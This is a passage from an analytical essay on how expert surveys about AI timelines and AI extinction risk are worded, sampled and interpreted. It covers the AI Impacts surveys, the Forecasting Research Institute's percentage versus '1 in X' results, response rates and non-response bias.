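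Respondents may also have taken the question to be about adoption. "Full automation of labour" sounds like a world in which nobody has a job, and if Sarma and colleagues could read it as requiring deployment, some respondents probably did too. But this is unlikely to account for all 56 years. The median respondent thought technological progress would probably be dramatically faster 30 years after HLMI, and it would be odd to expect that and also expect employers to take half a century to adopt machines that work better and more cheaply than their staff.

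The assumption that science continues without major disruption applied to the HLMI question but not to the one about occupations. This difference in the instructions can explain only a little of the gap between the answers. For it to reduce a 65% chance by late 2051 to 22%, respondents would have to believe that a disruption severe enough to prevent full automation by then was about two-thirds likely.

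Adamczewski found that the 2023 forecasts for all occupations formed two large clusters for dates such as 2080 and 2100, one near 0% and the other near 100%. The HLMI forecasts did not split this way. We would expect this split if some respondents read the question as meaning nearly all jobs and others as meaning every job. It could also reflect a real disagreement about whether some jobs will ever be automatable.

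Adamczewski deals with the gap by pooling the answers to both questions, which gives a 50% chance by 2073 for the 2023 round. Pooling is reasonable if both questions describe the same event and the gap comes only from their wording, because the wording effects may then partly cancel out. If respondents had two different events in mind, 2073 is not a forecast of either. A new survey would do better to remove the ambiguity than to average over it.

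### Fixing the year or fixing the probability

Grace's team asks about dates in two forms. The **fixed-years form** gives respondents a period, such as 20 years, and asks for the probability of HLMI within it. The **fixed-probabilities form** gives them a probability, such as 50%, and asks how many years it will take for HLMI to become that likely. Each respondent gets only one of the two forms throughout.

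The fixed-years form gives later dates than the fixed-probabilities form, though the two would give the same results if people had a complete forecast in mind. In 2023 the 50% date for HLMI was 34 years away in the fixed-years form and 17 in the fixed-probabilities form. The effect also appears for nearer, more concrete milestones. Adamczewski shows that the median respondent in the fixed-years form gave a 50% chance that retail sales jobs would be automatable by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities form, about 85% of respondents put the 50% date in 2043 or earlier.

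The next table gives the median answers from the 2023 round. Where there are answers on both sides of 25 years, the last column gives a straight-line interpolation between them.

| Milestone | Form | Median answers | At 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Fixed years | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 | About 35% |
| HLMI | Fixed probabilities | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | About 57% |
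| All occupations | Fixed years | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 | About 3% |
| All occupations | Fixed probabilities | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | Below 10% |

The survey's 25-year estimates therefore range from 3% to 57%, depending on the milestone and the question form. The gap between tasks and occupations appears in both forms, so the choice of form did not create it. The figures for occupations are lower than the 22% given earlier partly because they are medians, while the 22% comes from an average of all respondents' curves. In the fixed-years form, for example, the mean estimate for all occupations within 20 years was 12%, but the median was 2%.

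Nobody knows which form is more accurate, because none of these milestones has a known date yet. For a 25-year horizon, the fixed-years form is the better choice because respondents directly give the probability the planner wants, the one for late 2051. With the other form, respondents give years, often round ones, and an analyst has to fit a curve to estimate that probability. In 2016 the median answers for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of full automation were 50, 100 and 200 years, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, which gives little information about year 25.

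The fixed-years form also suits people who think the event will never happen, because they can answer 0% instead of having to invent a year. Gruetzemacher and colleagues treated any answer above 5,000 years as "never", and 15 of their 164 respondents gave at least one such answer. In the 2023 AI Impacts data, a few enormous answers raised the mean wait for a 50% chance of full automation to about 784,000 years.

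The fixed-years form may produce later forecasts, so a careful survey would give a random minority of respondents the other form instead. The difference between the two groups' answers would show how much the result depends on the form.

### Three wordings for extinction

Grace's team also randomly gives each respondent one of three versions of its question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. In the first, respondents estimate the probability that future AI advances cause this outcome, with no deadline. The second adds "within the next 100 years". The third has no deadline and covers only cases where the cause is human inability to control advanced AI.

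The version with no deadline or specified cause covers everything in the other two, so its median should be the highest, but in 2023 it was not. AI Impacts reports that one of the three medians was 10% and the others were 5%. Felton (2024), in *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, gives 5% for both the general and the 100-year versions (he calls the figures means, but they are medians), so the 10% must belong to the loss-of-control version. Respondents asked about loss of control therefore gave a higher median than the different respondents asked about catastrophe from any cause.

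AI Impacts reads the similar medians as a sign of robustness, because the median researcher gives at least 5% whichever way the question is phrased. Near-equal answers can also be coherent. Someone who expects HLMI by mid-century and thinks loss of control is the main danger could reasonably place nearly all the risk in the next 100 years and attribute nearly all of it to loss of control.

The other reading is that respondents were insensitive to scope, meaning they reacted to the general topic and paid little attention to how much the question covered. On this view, they answered 5% because they felt that AI catastrophe was unlikely but worth taking seriously, and they would have given much the same number for 50 years or 500. Their higher answer to the narrower question supports this reading. Naming loss of control may have brought a vivid scenario to mind.

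The Forecasting Research Institute's survey after its tournament contains a clearer example. The institute asked about transformative AI by 2070 under the output definition, and also whether world output would pass the same 115% mark by 2100. A later deadline can't make the event less likely, yet Hadshar's figures show that every group's median was lower for 2100. Superforecasters gave 3.8% by 2070 and 3% by 2100, experts in general 16% and 10%, and experts on AI 15% and 5%. Calling the event "transformative AI" seems to have affected the answers more than the extra 30 years did.

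Both readings of the extinction medians can be partly right. The answers are good evidence that the typical AI researcher does not dismiss the risk, but poor evidence of how the risk is spread over time, which a 25-year estimate needs. A survey could test whether the deadline affects answers by giving random groups deadlines of 25, 50 and 100 years. If all three groups gave 5%, the deadline would not be affecting their answers.

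### Converting a century into 25 years

With only a 100-year answer to work from, an analyst may want to scale it down. The usual method assumes a constant hazard, which is the constant-chance rule applied to catastrophe instead of arrival. A century is four periods of 25 years. If p25 is the chance of catastrophe in one of them, the chance of getting through all four is (1 − p25)⁴. This must equal 1 − p100, where p100 is the chance over the century, so

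p25 = 1 − (1 − p100)^(1/4)

A 10% risk over a century becomes 2.6% over 25 years, and a 5% risk becomes 1.3%. For risks this small, dividing by four gives almost the same result.

A constant hazard makes sense for supervolcanoes, which are about as likely to erupt in one quarter of the century as in another. It makes much less sense for AI if most of the danger comes around the time that transformative systems first appear. In that case the risk by late 2051 depends on how likely they are to have arrived by then:

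p25 ≈ p100 × (chance of arrival within 25 years) / (chance of arrival within 100 years)

Like the earlier 6.5% illustration, this calculation assumes that the risk comes all at once on arrival and doesn't depend on the date. Under the constant-chance rule, the 2024 HLMI forecast gives a 62% chance of arrival within 25 years of late 2026 and a 98% chance within a century. The same 10% risk over the century then means a 6.3% risk over the first 25 years, more than twice the constant-hazard figure. With the forecast for all occupations (21% and 61%), the 25-year risk is 3.4%. For someone certain that transformative AI cannot arrive before 2060, the risk by 2051 is close to zero, apart from any risk from weaker systems.

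The converted estimate can therefore be too low or too high, and the 100-year answer alone doesn't show which. Asking about 2051 directly is much safer.

### Deciding what counts as a catastrophe

AI Impacts acknowledges that its phrase about disempowerment makes the answers hard to interpret. It included the phrase to cover futures that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people survive. But when a respondent answers 10%, AI Impacts can't tell how much of that is for literal extinction, and some respondents mentioned other kinds of disaster in their comments. Svenska Dagbladet's question has a clear deadline but a similar problem. It counts any permanent loss of control "comparable" to extinction, so respondents have to decide what is comparable.

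A numerical threshold is clearer. In late spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. Observers could agree on whether that many people had died, though they might still argue about whether AI was the cause. The threshold excludes futures in which everyone survives but humanity permanently loses control, so those need a separate question.

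Combining several outcomes in one question tends to hide which one explains an expert's answer. According to IDM, the MIT panel joined its thresholds with "or", so an expert who thinks AI-assisted fraud could easily cost $100 billion can give a high probability of catastrophe without expecting any deaths.

### A predicted vote reported as a probability

Readers can misinterpret a survey result even when the question has a clear deadline, as happened with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's 23% for rapid progress by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress, then asked what percentage of panellists would later choose each as the best match for the state of AI at the end of 2030. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute announced in November 2025 as a 23% chance.

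Readers raised two objections. The first was that panellists had to choose the best match from three options, and even the slow scenario assumed substantial progress. In it, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and some homes had robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher. Panellists who expected less still had to choose the slow scenario. The institute agreed that it should have said "best matching".

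The more serious objection was that a share of votes is not a probability. Suppose a forecaster sees a 30% chance of a future in which 70% of the panel would choose "rapid", and a 70% chance of one in which only 5% would. The average predicted share is

0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 5% = 24.5%

But this forecaster gives "rapid" a 30% chance of winning the vote. The two numbers are guaranteed to match only if the panel is certain to be unanimous whatever happens.

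One of the report's authors defended the design on the grounds that no official statistic measures "rapid progress" and that having the panel judge the outcome lets the institute reward accurate predictions. Being able to reward accuracy is an advantage, but it doesn't make the prediction a probability. By early December 2025 the institute had corrected both the report and the announcement.

### A model question

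A survey about the next 25 years could put the arrival question like this:

> What is the probability that, by 31 December 2051, AI will be doing at least half of the work that people did for pay in 2026, measured in hours? Count work only if AI does it without human help, and include physical work. Allow for wars, bans and anything else that could slow AI down. Please also give your probabilities for 31 December 2036 and 31 December 2076.

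The wording "What is the probability" elicits the respondent's own belief, not a prediction of how others will vote. The calendar date means the same thing whenever someone reads the question. "Will be doing" makes the question about use, so respondents don't have to separate feasibility from adoption, and it brings the event closer to the social change that "transformative AI" describes. The threshold of one half comes from Gruetzemacher and colleagues' definition, and it keeps the last few hard-to-automate tasks from determining when the event occurs. Work is measured in hours, and the reference to 2026 keeps the list of tasks fixed as new jobs appear. Some of that work will disappear, so the survey team should decide in advance how to count it.

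"Without human help" excludes AI that only makes workers faster. Including physical work makes it clear that robots matter, so respondents don't have to decide this for themselves. The sentence about wars and bans makes the answer an overall probability, whereas the HLMI question assumes that science continues undisturbed. The extra dates show how each person spreads the probability over time, and seeing them together reminds respondents that a later deadline cannot make the event less likely. The question should come before any about particular jobs, because those may have affected the forecasts for full automation.

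The catastrophe question can use the same deadline:

> What is the probability that, by 31 December 2051, AI will have caused the deaths of at least 10% of the world's population within five years? Count deaths from people's deliberate use of AI as well as from systems that nobody could control. Count them whether or not AI is doing half of all work by then.

The 10% threshold can be counted, and the five-year limit excludes harm that builds up over decades. Without the sentence about deliberate use, respondents would disagree about whether to include an engineered pandemic. The final sentence covers catastrophes from weaker AI, which respondents could easily forget after thinking about transformative systems. Since many answers will be small, the survey team also has to choose between asking for a percentage and asking for "1 in X", and that choice can affect the answers more than anything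 in the wording.

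## Choosing whom to ask and accounting for those who do not answer

To answer the model question about when AI will be doing half of today's paid work, a person would ideally understand how fast the technology is improving, how quickly employers adopt new machines and what governments might do to slow things down. The catastrophe question would also call for knowledge of weapons, public health and the behaviour of systems that nobody has built yet. Nobody is an expert on all of this, so a survey team has to choose among people who each know part of it. It also has to work out whether the people who answer think like those who don't.

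### Who knows what

Survey teams like to recruit authors at AI venues because they know how the research is going and which problems are hard, and because conference proceedings provide a public list of their names. Anyone missing from the list a team uses for invitations, called the sampling frame, has no chance of taking part. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that AI Impacts leaves out the leading conferences on AI ethics. Grace and colleagues found that authors from the four venues they added in 2023 had much the same opinions as those from the original two. But all six venues are mainly technical, so we can't infer from this what ethics researchers would say.

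Staff at frontier AI companies have worked with models that outsiders haven't seen, but the public mostly hears from them one at a time. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The nonprofit Palisade Research has filmed interviews with 22 people and released 12, all with current or former staff of the big AI companies. One interviewee, Geoffrey Irving, puts the chance of extinction at about one in two. SMARTmania reports that Palisade admits it recruited through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are over-represented.

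Such statements are not a proper sample of employees' views, because nobody counts the colleagues who kept quiet. To get one, a company would have to let an outside team ask all its staff, or a random selection of them, the same questions anonymously. This is feasible, since Anthropic has already surveyed its staff about the automation of their own jobs. It is less certain that employees would answer candidly about the dangers of their employer's product.

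AI safety researchers know the arguments about loss of control best, but many chose the field because those arguments had persuaded them. Interviews are useful for learning their reasons but not for measuring how common each opinion is. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which is based on 17 interviews, warns that participants who didn't express a view may not have disagreed with it, because not every interview covered every topic.

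Data scientists who apply models inside banks, hospitals and retailers see how long an organisation takes to change its habits once a model works. That knowledge is useful when a survey defines AI's arrival by its use. Data scientists may know no more than other well-informed people about whether a far more capable system could escape human control. Superforecasters are the only one of these groups selected for forecasting skill, but they earned their records on short-run questions and may not know much about AI.

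A survey team would do best to ask several groups the same questions and publish each group's answers separately, as the Forecasting Research Institute does for experts, superforecasters and the public. A pooled figure would depend heavily on how many people from each group replied.

### Finding the data scientists

AI Impacts and Cybernews both recruit people who have published, so their samples exclude practitioners who never publish, such as a data scientist who builds fraud models for a bank. Surveys that ask such people about long-run AI risk seem to be rare. Gruetzemacher and colleagues described their 2018 respondents as AI practitioners, but they recruited them at AI conferences and asked about automation, not catastrophe. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) did ask about catastrophic risk (P(doom) is slang for its probability), but only 16.3%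 of the respondents, at most 18 people, worked in industry.

Job titles are an unreliable way to select experts. The same job may be called data scientist at one company and analyst, statistician or machine-learning engineer at another, and some data scientists mostly make charts. It is safer to select people by what they do. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) was meant to cover scientists who program, so it asked respondents how often they programmed for their research and excluded the 102 who never did. One of the first 40 respondents, from the private sector, described programming that had nothing to do with science. The survey then added a question about whether the respondent's group publishes peer-reviewed work, which excluded nine more people.

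A team could build a sampling frame of data scientists in a similar way, starting from employers. It would draw companies and public bodies at random from a business register, separately for each industry and size of organisation, and invite everyone there whose job title suggests work with data. The list of titles would be broad, and the first survey question would determine who qualifies, for example by asking whether the person has regularly built, tested or maintained a statistical or machine-learning model in the past 12 months.

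This makes the response rate harder to calculate. Suppose the team invites 5,000 people, 600 reply and 450 of those turn out to be data scientists. Dividing 450 by 5,000 gives 9%, which understates the response rate among data scientists, because many of the people who didn't reply aren't data scientists. If the share of data scientists is three-quarters in both groups, the list contains 3,750 data scientists and 12% of them answered.

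Posting a link online is much cheaper. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey about programming with AI, recruited participants by emailing students at one US university and posting on developer blogs, Reddit, Discord and Slack. It received 48 usable responses and has no response rate, because nobody knows how many people saw the posts. Such a sample may be acceptable for studying how programming feels, but it is a weak basis for estimating what share of a profession holds an opinion.

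### How AI Impacts recruits

For the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts listed everyone who had published in 2022 at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI or in JMLR, and found email addresses for 92% of them, or 20,066 people. It put the addresses in random order and offered payment to the first 1,003 but not to the next 1,003. After comparing the two groups' response rates over four days, it decided to offer everyone $50, which respondents could take as a gift card or prepaid card or give to charity.

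The team also sent an advance notice and many reminders. In 2022, 8–9% of people responded to the first invitations, and reminders raised this to about 17%. During that round, Grace put different organisations' logos on the invitation, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. The response was about the same whichever logos she used. She does not regard this as a careful experiment, but it suggests that recognising the organisers did not make people much more likely to respond.

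The invitation was deliberately vague, giving the topic as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk, so people worried about extinction had no special reason to open it. Anyone who opened it could look at three pages before having to answer a question, and only the third page mentioned extinction. About 15% of those who looked at the survey left without answering anything. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so very few can have left partway through in protest.

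Finally, the team looked up public information about people who had not responded. Women were 66% as likely to take part as invitees in general. But they made up only about a tenth of the pool, so even if every woman disagreed with every man, correcting the imbalance would move a result by less than four percentage points. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely to take part. They tended to expect HLMI sooner and to give higher extinction estimates, so having too few of them means the survey slightly understates how worried invitees are.

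Mitchell, who ignored her own invitation, guessed that busy senior people would be missing from the survey. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were indeed only 69% as likely to respond. Among those who did respond, 59% gave an "extremely bad" outcome from HLMI at least a 5% chance, close to the 58% among all respondents. But the share was only 48% among people who had spent 20 years or more in their field.

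### What a response rate counts

AI Impacts reports a 15% response rate for its 2023 survey and about 10% for 2024. It defends the 2023 rate by citing an analysis of 199 surveys. The median response rate in that analysis was 26%, but the analysis would predict only about 10% for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people.

Response rates are hard to compare between surveys because teams calculate them differently. AI Impacts divides the number of people who answered at least one question by the number of working email addresses. *Success in Science* (2026) reports 21% for a survey of scientists in Poland, but that is the share who opened it. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, report 7.6%, the share of invitees who started their survey. Grace puts the rate for that survey at 4%, which matches the share whose answers O'Donovan's team analysed.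 The rates in the next table are all completed surveys divided by invitations.

| Survey | Invited | Completed | Completed, as share of invited | Reported response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 20,066 | 2,650 | 13% | 15% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 99,516 | 5,318 | 5% | 7.6% |
| *Success in Science*, 2023 | 65,300 | 11,315 | 17% | 21% |

A high response rate does not fix a poorly chosen sampling frame. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. About 72% of the audience answered beforehand, a much higher rate than most surveys achieve. Among the 89 people whose answers Kestin and Soares could match before and after the talk, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment was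 in the 40–60% range before the talk. AI Impacts' respondents had given a median of 5% to a similar question in 2023. Some of the difference may come from the later date, the use of ranges as answers and an instruction to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. But much of it surely comes from surveying people who had chosen to attend a talk on the subject.

### Dietterich's refusal

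Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take part in 2023 but declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to being told to assume that HLMI will one day exist, which not every researcher accepts. He also doubted that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis, and would rather see money go to studies that assess each risk properly. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction.

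If researchers who share Dietterich's views tend to refuse to take part, the results will overstate how worried the field is. This is non-response bias, which arises when those who answer differ in opinion from those who don't. Grace's best reply is that the 2023 median of 5% was the same among people who had given the subject little thought and so had little reason to campaign about it.

The same fact does less to answer Dietterich's doubts about quality, because AI Impacts gave "I can't remember thinking about this" as its example of "very little" thought. Grace replies that at least one survey should measure whether most AI researchers consider the risk a concern.

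His complaint about assuming HLMI does little to undermine the headline figures. Only one of the extinction-related questions includes that assumption, and in 2023 its mean answer was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the general question without it. The assumption clearly didn't inflate the higher figure, but this comparison doesn't show that it lowers people's estimates, because the two questions have different formats. Half of the respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction.

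Another team's results cast more doubt on the 5% median. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues of authors at NeurIPS and ICML, the two venues that AI Impacts used in 2022. About 20% of those invited took part, and the median for an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in AI Impacts' 2016 and 2022 surveys. Two percent is not negligible, but a 25-year estimate based on it would be less than half as large as one based on 5%.

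### What a 10% response leaves open

In the 2024 round, about 10% of those invited replied, and 51% of the answers to the extinction questions put the risk at 10% or more. What share of everyone invited would have said the same? If r is the response rate and s the share among respondents, the share in the whole population lies between

r × s  and  r × s + (1 − r)

The lower limit assumes that no non-respondent would have given 10% or more, and the upper limit assumes that all of them would have. With r = 0.10 and s = 0.51, the limits are 5.1% and 95.1%, so without further assumptions we can infer almost nothing from the survey about the 90% who did not reply.

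Neither extreme is plausible, so a more useful question is how different the non-respondents would have to be to change the conclusion. For the median across all invitees to be at least 10%, at least half of them must give 10% or more, which requires 49.9% of the non-respondents to do so. That is barely below the 51% of respondents who did, so the 10% median holds only if non-respondents are almost as worried as respondents. The 5% median from 2023 is less sensitive to non-response. On the question about extremely bad outcomes, 57.8% of respondents gave 5% or more, and the median would hold if at least 48.6% of non-respondents did the same.

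Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10% of non-respondents don't reply because of their opinions, though she doubts that the figure is so high. If it is right, and if all these people would put the risk at zero while the other non-respondents resemble those who replied, the results would shift slightly. For 2023, the share putting the risk at 5% or more would fall from 57.8% to 52.9%, and the median would stay at 5%. For 2024, the share putting it at 10% or more would fall from 51% to 46%, and the median would drop below 10%.

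A team can narrow the limits by pursuing a small random sample of non-respondents much harder. Grace suggests paying some people far more than $50 and measuring the effect. For example, a team might offer $200 each to 400 people who ignored the original invitation. If half of them answer, and 40% of those put the risk at 10% or more, the share of the whole population who would do so lies between 23% and 68%, ignoring sampling error. That range is half as wide as before, and the payments total about $40,000, compared with $100,000 for paying 2,000 ordinary respondents $50 each.

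### Why 3% can be worried and the median still be 10%

O'Donovan and colleagues chose not to ask for probabilities. They argue that doing so treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and divided researchers are. The team invited people who had posted AI papers on the preprint server arXiv between 2020 and early 2024, including scientists who apply AI in other fields. It offered no payment. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories, and existential risk accounted for 3.4% of the answers.

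This is compatible with a 10% median, because the question lets each respondent name only one worry. If every researcher saw a 10% chance of extinction but worried more about fraud, nobody would name extinction.

The answers were also spread across many categories, the largest of which, malicious use, had only 10.6%. The coders counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately from existential risk. Together, these three categories account for at most 8.4%, because one answer could fall into several categories. Karanam, the main coder, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% for existential risk "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI.

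People also name a danger more readily when it is on a list. Playtech reports that 20.4% of researchers in the October 2026 Cybernews poll chose AI with unintended goals as the greatest risk of the next ten years, behind human misuse at 37.9%. The events of 2026 and the small sample may explain part of the difference from O'Donovan and colleagues' results, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of question format.

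Their survey also found that 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, which is harder to reconcile with a 10% median. Someone who took a 10% chance of extinction seriously would need to expect enormous benefits to agree. Some researchers do, and others may have been thinking of today's products. But many who write "10%" in a survey may not hold that belief firmly enough for it to affect their other opinions.

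### Does knowing the arguments change the answer?

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, and got 111 responses. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. Respondents rated how well they knew certain terms and how much they agreed with nine statements. They gave no probabilities, so the results can't confirm or refute any median estimate.

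Many respondents knew little of the safety literature. Sixty-three percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Even so, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Someone can be concerned about a risk and still think others exaggerate it, and at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements, since the two figures add up to 120%.

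Respondents who knew AI safety terms were less sceptical of the risks. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a weak negative correlation (−0.23) with thinking the risks overstated, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other.

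Field suggests that scepticism may come from not knowing the research, but people who are already worried may also be more likely to read about it. In a small experiment within the survey, respondents read one of four randomly assigned passages, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Their opinions hardly changed. This is some evidence against the idea that sceptics simply haven't heard the arguments, though respondents read for only a few minutes and only 87 people continued to the final part of the survey.

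A survey about 2051 should ask respondents how familiar they are with the subject and report results for each level of familiarity. These questions should come at the end, so that a list of alarming technical terms can't influence the estimates.

### How many people to invite

Even a perfectly representative sample differs a little from the population by chance. For a share near 50%, the number of answers needed for a margin of error e, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

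n = 1.96² × 0.25 / e²

A margin of error of five percentage points requires 385 answers, or 3,850 invitations at a 10% response rate. Testing four versions of a question, with the same margin for each, requires 1,540 answers and 15,400 invitations. AI Impacts' list of about 20,000 authors is long enough for that. The imaginary list of 3,750 data scientists, with its 450 answers, would be enough for only one version.

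Comparing versions takes even more people, because chance affects both results. With 385 answers per version, the margin of error on the difference between two versions is about seven points. Reducing it to five points takes 769 answers per version, or about 15,400 invitations for two versions.

Inviting more people does not reduce non-response bias. The 1,489 answers to the extinction questions in 2024 have a margin of error of about 2.5 points, but the true figure could lie anywhere in a 90-point range, depending on how the non-respondents would have answered. Once a team has a few hundred answers per version, its money is usually better spent on reminders and on following up non-respondents than on inviting more people.

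## Why people misstate small probabilities

Even a representative sample gives a poor estimate if respondents give numbers that don't match what they believe. Someone who thinks an event has a 50% chance can overstate it by a factor of two at most, but someone who thinks the chance is one in a million overstates it by a factor of 10,000 by writing 1%.

### One sample, two very different answers

The clearest evidence of the problem comes from a side project to the 2022 existential-risk tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute describes in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The institute put the questions about existential risk to 912 college graduates to compare their answers with those of the tournament's superforecasters and experts. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts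 think about existential risks*, that it recruited the graduates through Prolific, an online survey platform.

When the institute asked for percentages, the graduates' median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both fell between the superforecasters' and the experts' medians, so neither looked odd.

The institute then surveyed the same sample again with a different form. The form listed ten events of known probability, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then gave their own estimates by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median for human extinction by 2100 fell by a factor of 750,000 to 1 in 15 million, which is 50 times less likely than one person's death by lightning. The median for extinction caused by AI fell by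 a factor of 600,000 to 1 in 30 million.

Nobody can tell from this study what caused the drop, because the institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time. It also asked the question a second time, which may have suggested to some people that their first answer was wrong. Separating the causes would take four randomly assigned groups, two answering in percentages and two in "1 in X". One group in each pair would see the examples. A commenter on the institute's announcement proposed a similar test with two groups. One would see the tiny probabilities written as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning. The other would use "1 in X" but see only fairly common events, such as a die landing on five. The examples would be responsible if only the first group gave very small answers, and the format would be responsible if only the second group did.

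A later round suggests that the examples influenced at least some people's answers. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when the institute removed the lowest probabilities from the list, several respondents chose the lowest one left.

The lower answer is not clearly better. If the chance of extinction were 1 in 15 million in every 78-year period, the length of time from 2022 to 2100, humanity would last more than a billion years on average, which is longer than animals have existed. That risk seems far too low for a species with nuclear weapons. This check can't be used to reject the 5% answer, because the dangers behind it may be new, and it doesn't apply to the figure for AI alone.

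### Misjudging and misreporting

People misjudge a probability when their belief is wrong, and misreport it when the number they give doesn't express their belief. Better information can correct a misjudgement, but it doesn't help someone who has a sensible belief and can't find the right number for it.

During the interview, Karger showed how people misjudge small probabilities by asking Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning does, and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the true figure at around 1 in 50,000, so the example raised her estimate and brought it closer to his figure. Examples therefore don't always lower people's estimates, though one person's guess doesn't show that they help in general.

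Karger's example of a probable misreport comes from Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. He says she told a New York Times podcast that she had to be an optimist about AI causing human extinction, and then put the chance at about 15%. She may have meant "small" and picked a number that most people would call alarming, or she may have meant 15% and thought it optimistic compared with what others were saying.

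The graduates' answers are ambiguous in the same way. They may have thought extinction was almost impossible and overstated its probability because they were asked for a percentage, or they may have thought it was about 5% likely and later chose a very large X only to convey "very low". Karger suspects that people who give a low number often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. If that was true of the graduates, they had no precise belief to report and came up with a number on the spot each time.

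*Naive probability* (2019) fits this suspicion with a model of everyday reasoning in which people sort events into a few broad classes. "Unlikely" events have probabilities between about 0.14% and 11%, and "conceivable" events between one in a billion and 0.14%. The boundaries are only illustrative, but the "conceivable" class covers a factor of more than a million. Someone who thinks about extinction this way has no basis for choosing between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 million, so the form of the question can easily determine their answer.

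### Where the errors come from

People asked for a percentage tend to give a whole number. The smallest whole number above zero is 1%, so someone who believes the chance is 1 in 10,000 has to write 0, use decimals or overstate the risk a hundredfold. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests frequencies such as "1 in 1,000 people" for probabilities below 1%, because percentages that small need decimals. According to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, between 3% and 6% of the tournament's answers to four extinction questions were exactly zero, and most of the zeros came from superforecasters. Taken literally, zero means that no evidence could change the person's mind, which a superforecaster is unlikely to believe. Rounding a probability below 1% to a whole number can explain answers of 0% or 1%, but not the graduates' median of 5%.

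Some people write 50% when they mean "I don't know". In the model from *Naive probability*, everything from 11% to 89% is neither particularly likely nor particularly unlikely, and 50% is the natural number to give for that whole range. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens in AI surveys, because an answer of 50% looks the same whatever the person meant by it. Kestin and Soares report, for example, that the audience's mean answer before the Harvard talk on AI extinction was 50.5%. Many of those people had presumably come because they thought the danger was real, but the mean would be much the same if half of them had written 50% because they didn't know. The habit does no harm if the true chance is near 50%, but if it is 0.1%, each such answer is 500 times too high.

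Anchoring is the tendency for people's answers to move towards a number they have just seen. The percentage scale can be an anchor because it brings to mind numbers from 1 to 99, and a list containing 1 in 10 million can be one too. The respondents who chose the lowest number left on the list may have been anchored by it. They may also have chosen it because the list offered nothing lower, in which case they misreported their belief but did not change it.

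The layout of a question can affect even experts' probability estimates. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a project in which experts on cancer of the oesophagus had to mark probabilities on a line labelled only 0, 0.5 and 1. They were uncomfortable with so little guidance, and when they had to put several marks on the same line, they appeared to space them in a way that looked pleasing. The researchers also asked them to imagine 100 patients with certain characteristics, but the experts found this hard or impossible because the disease is rare in the Netherlands. A group of 100 is also too small to represent a chance below 1%.

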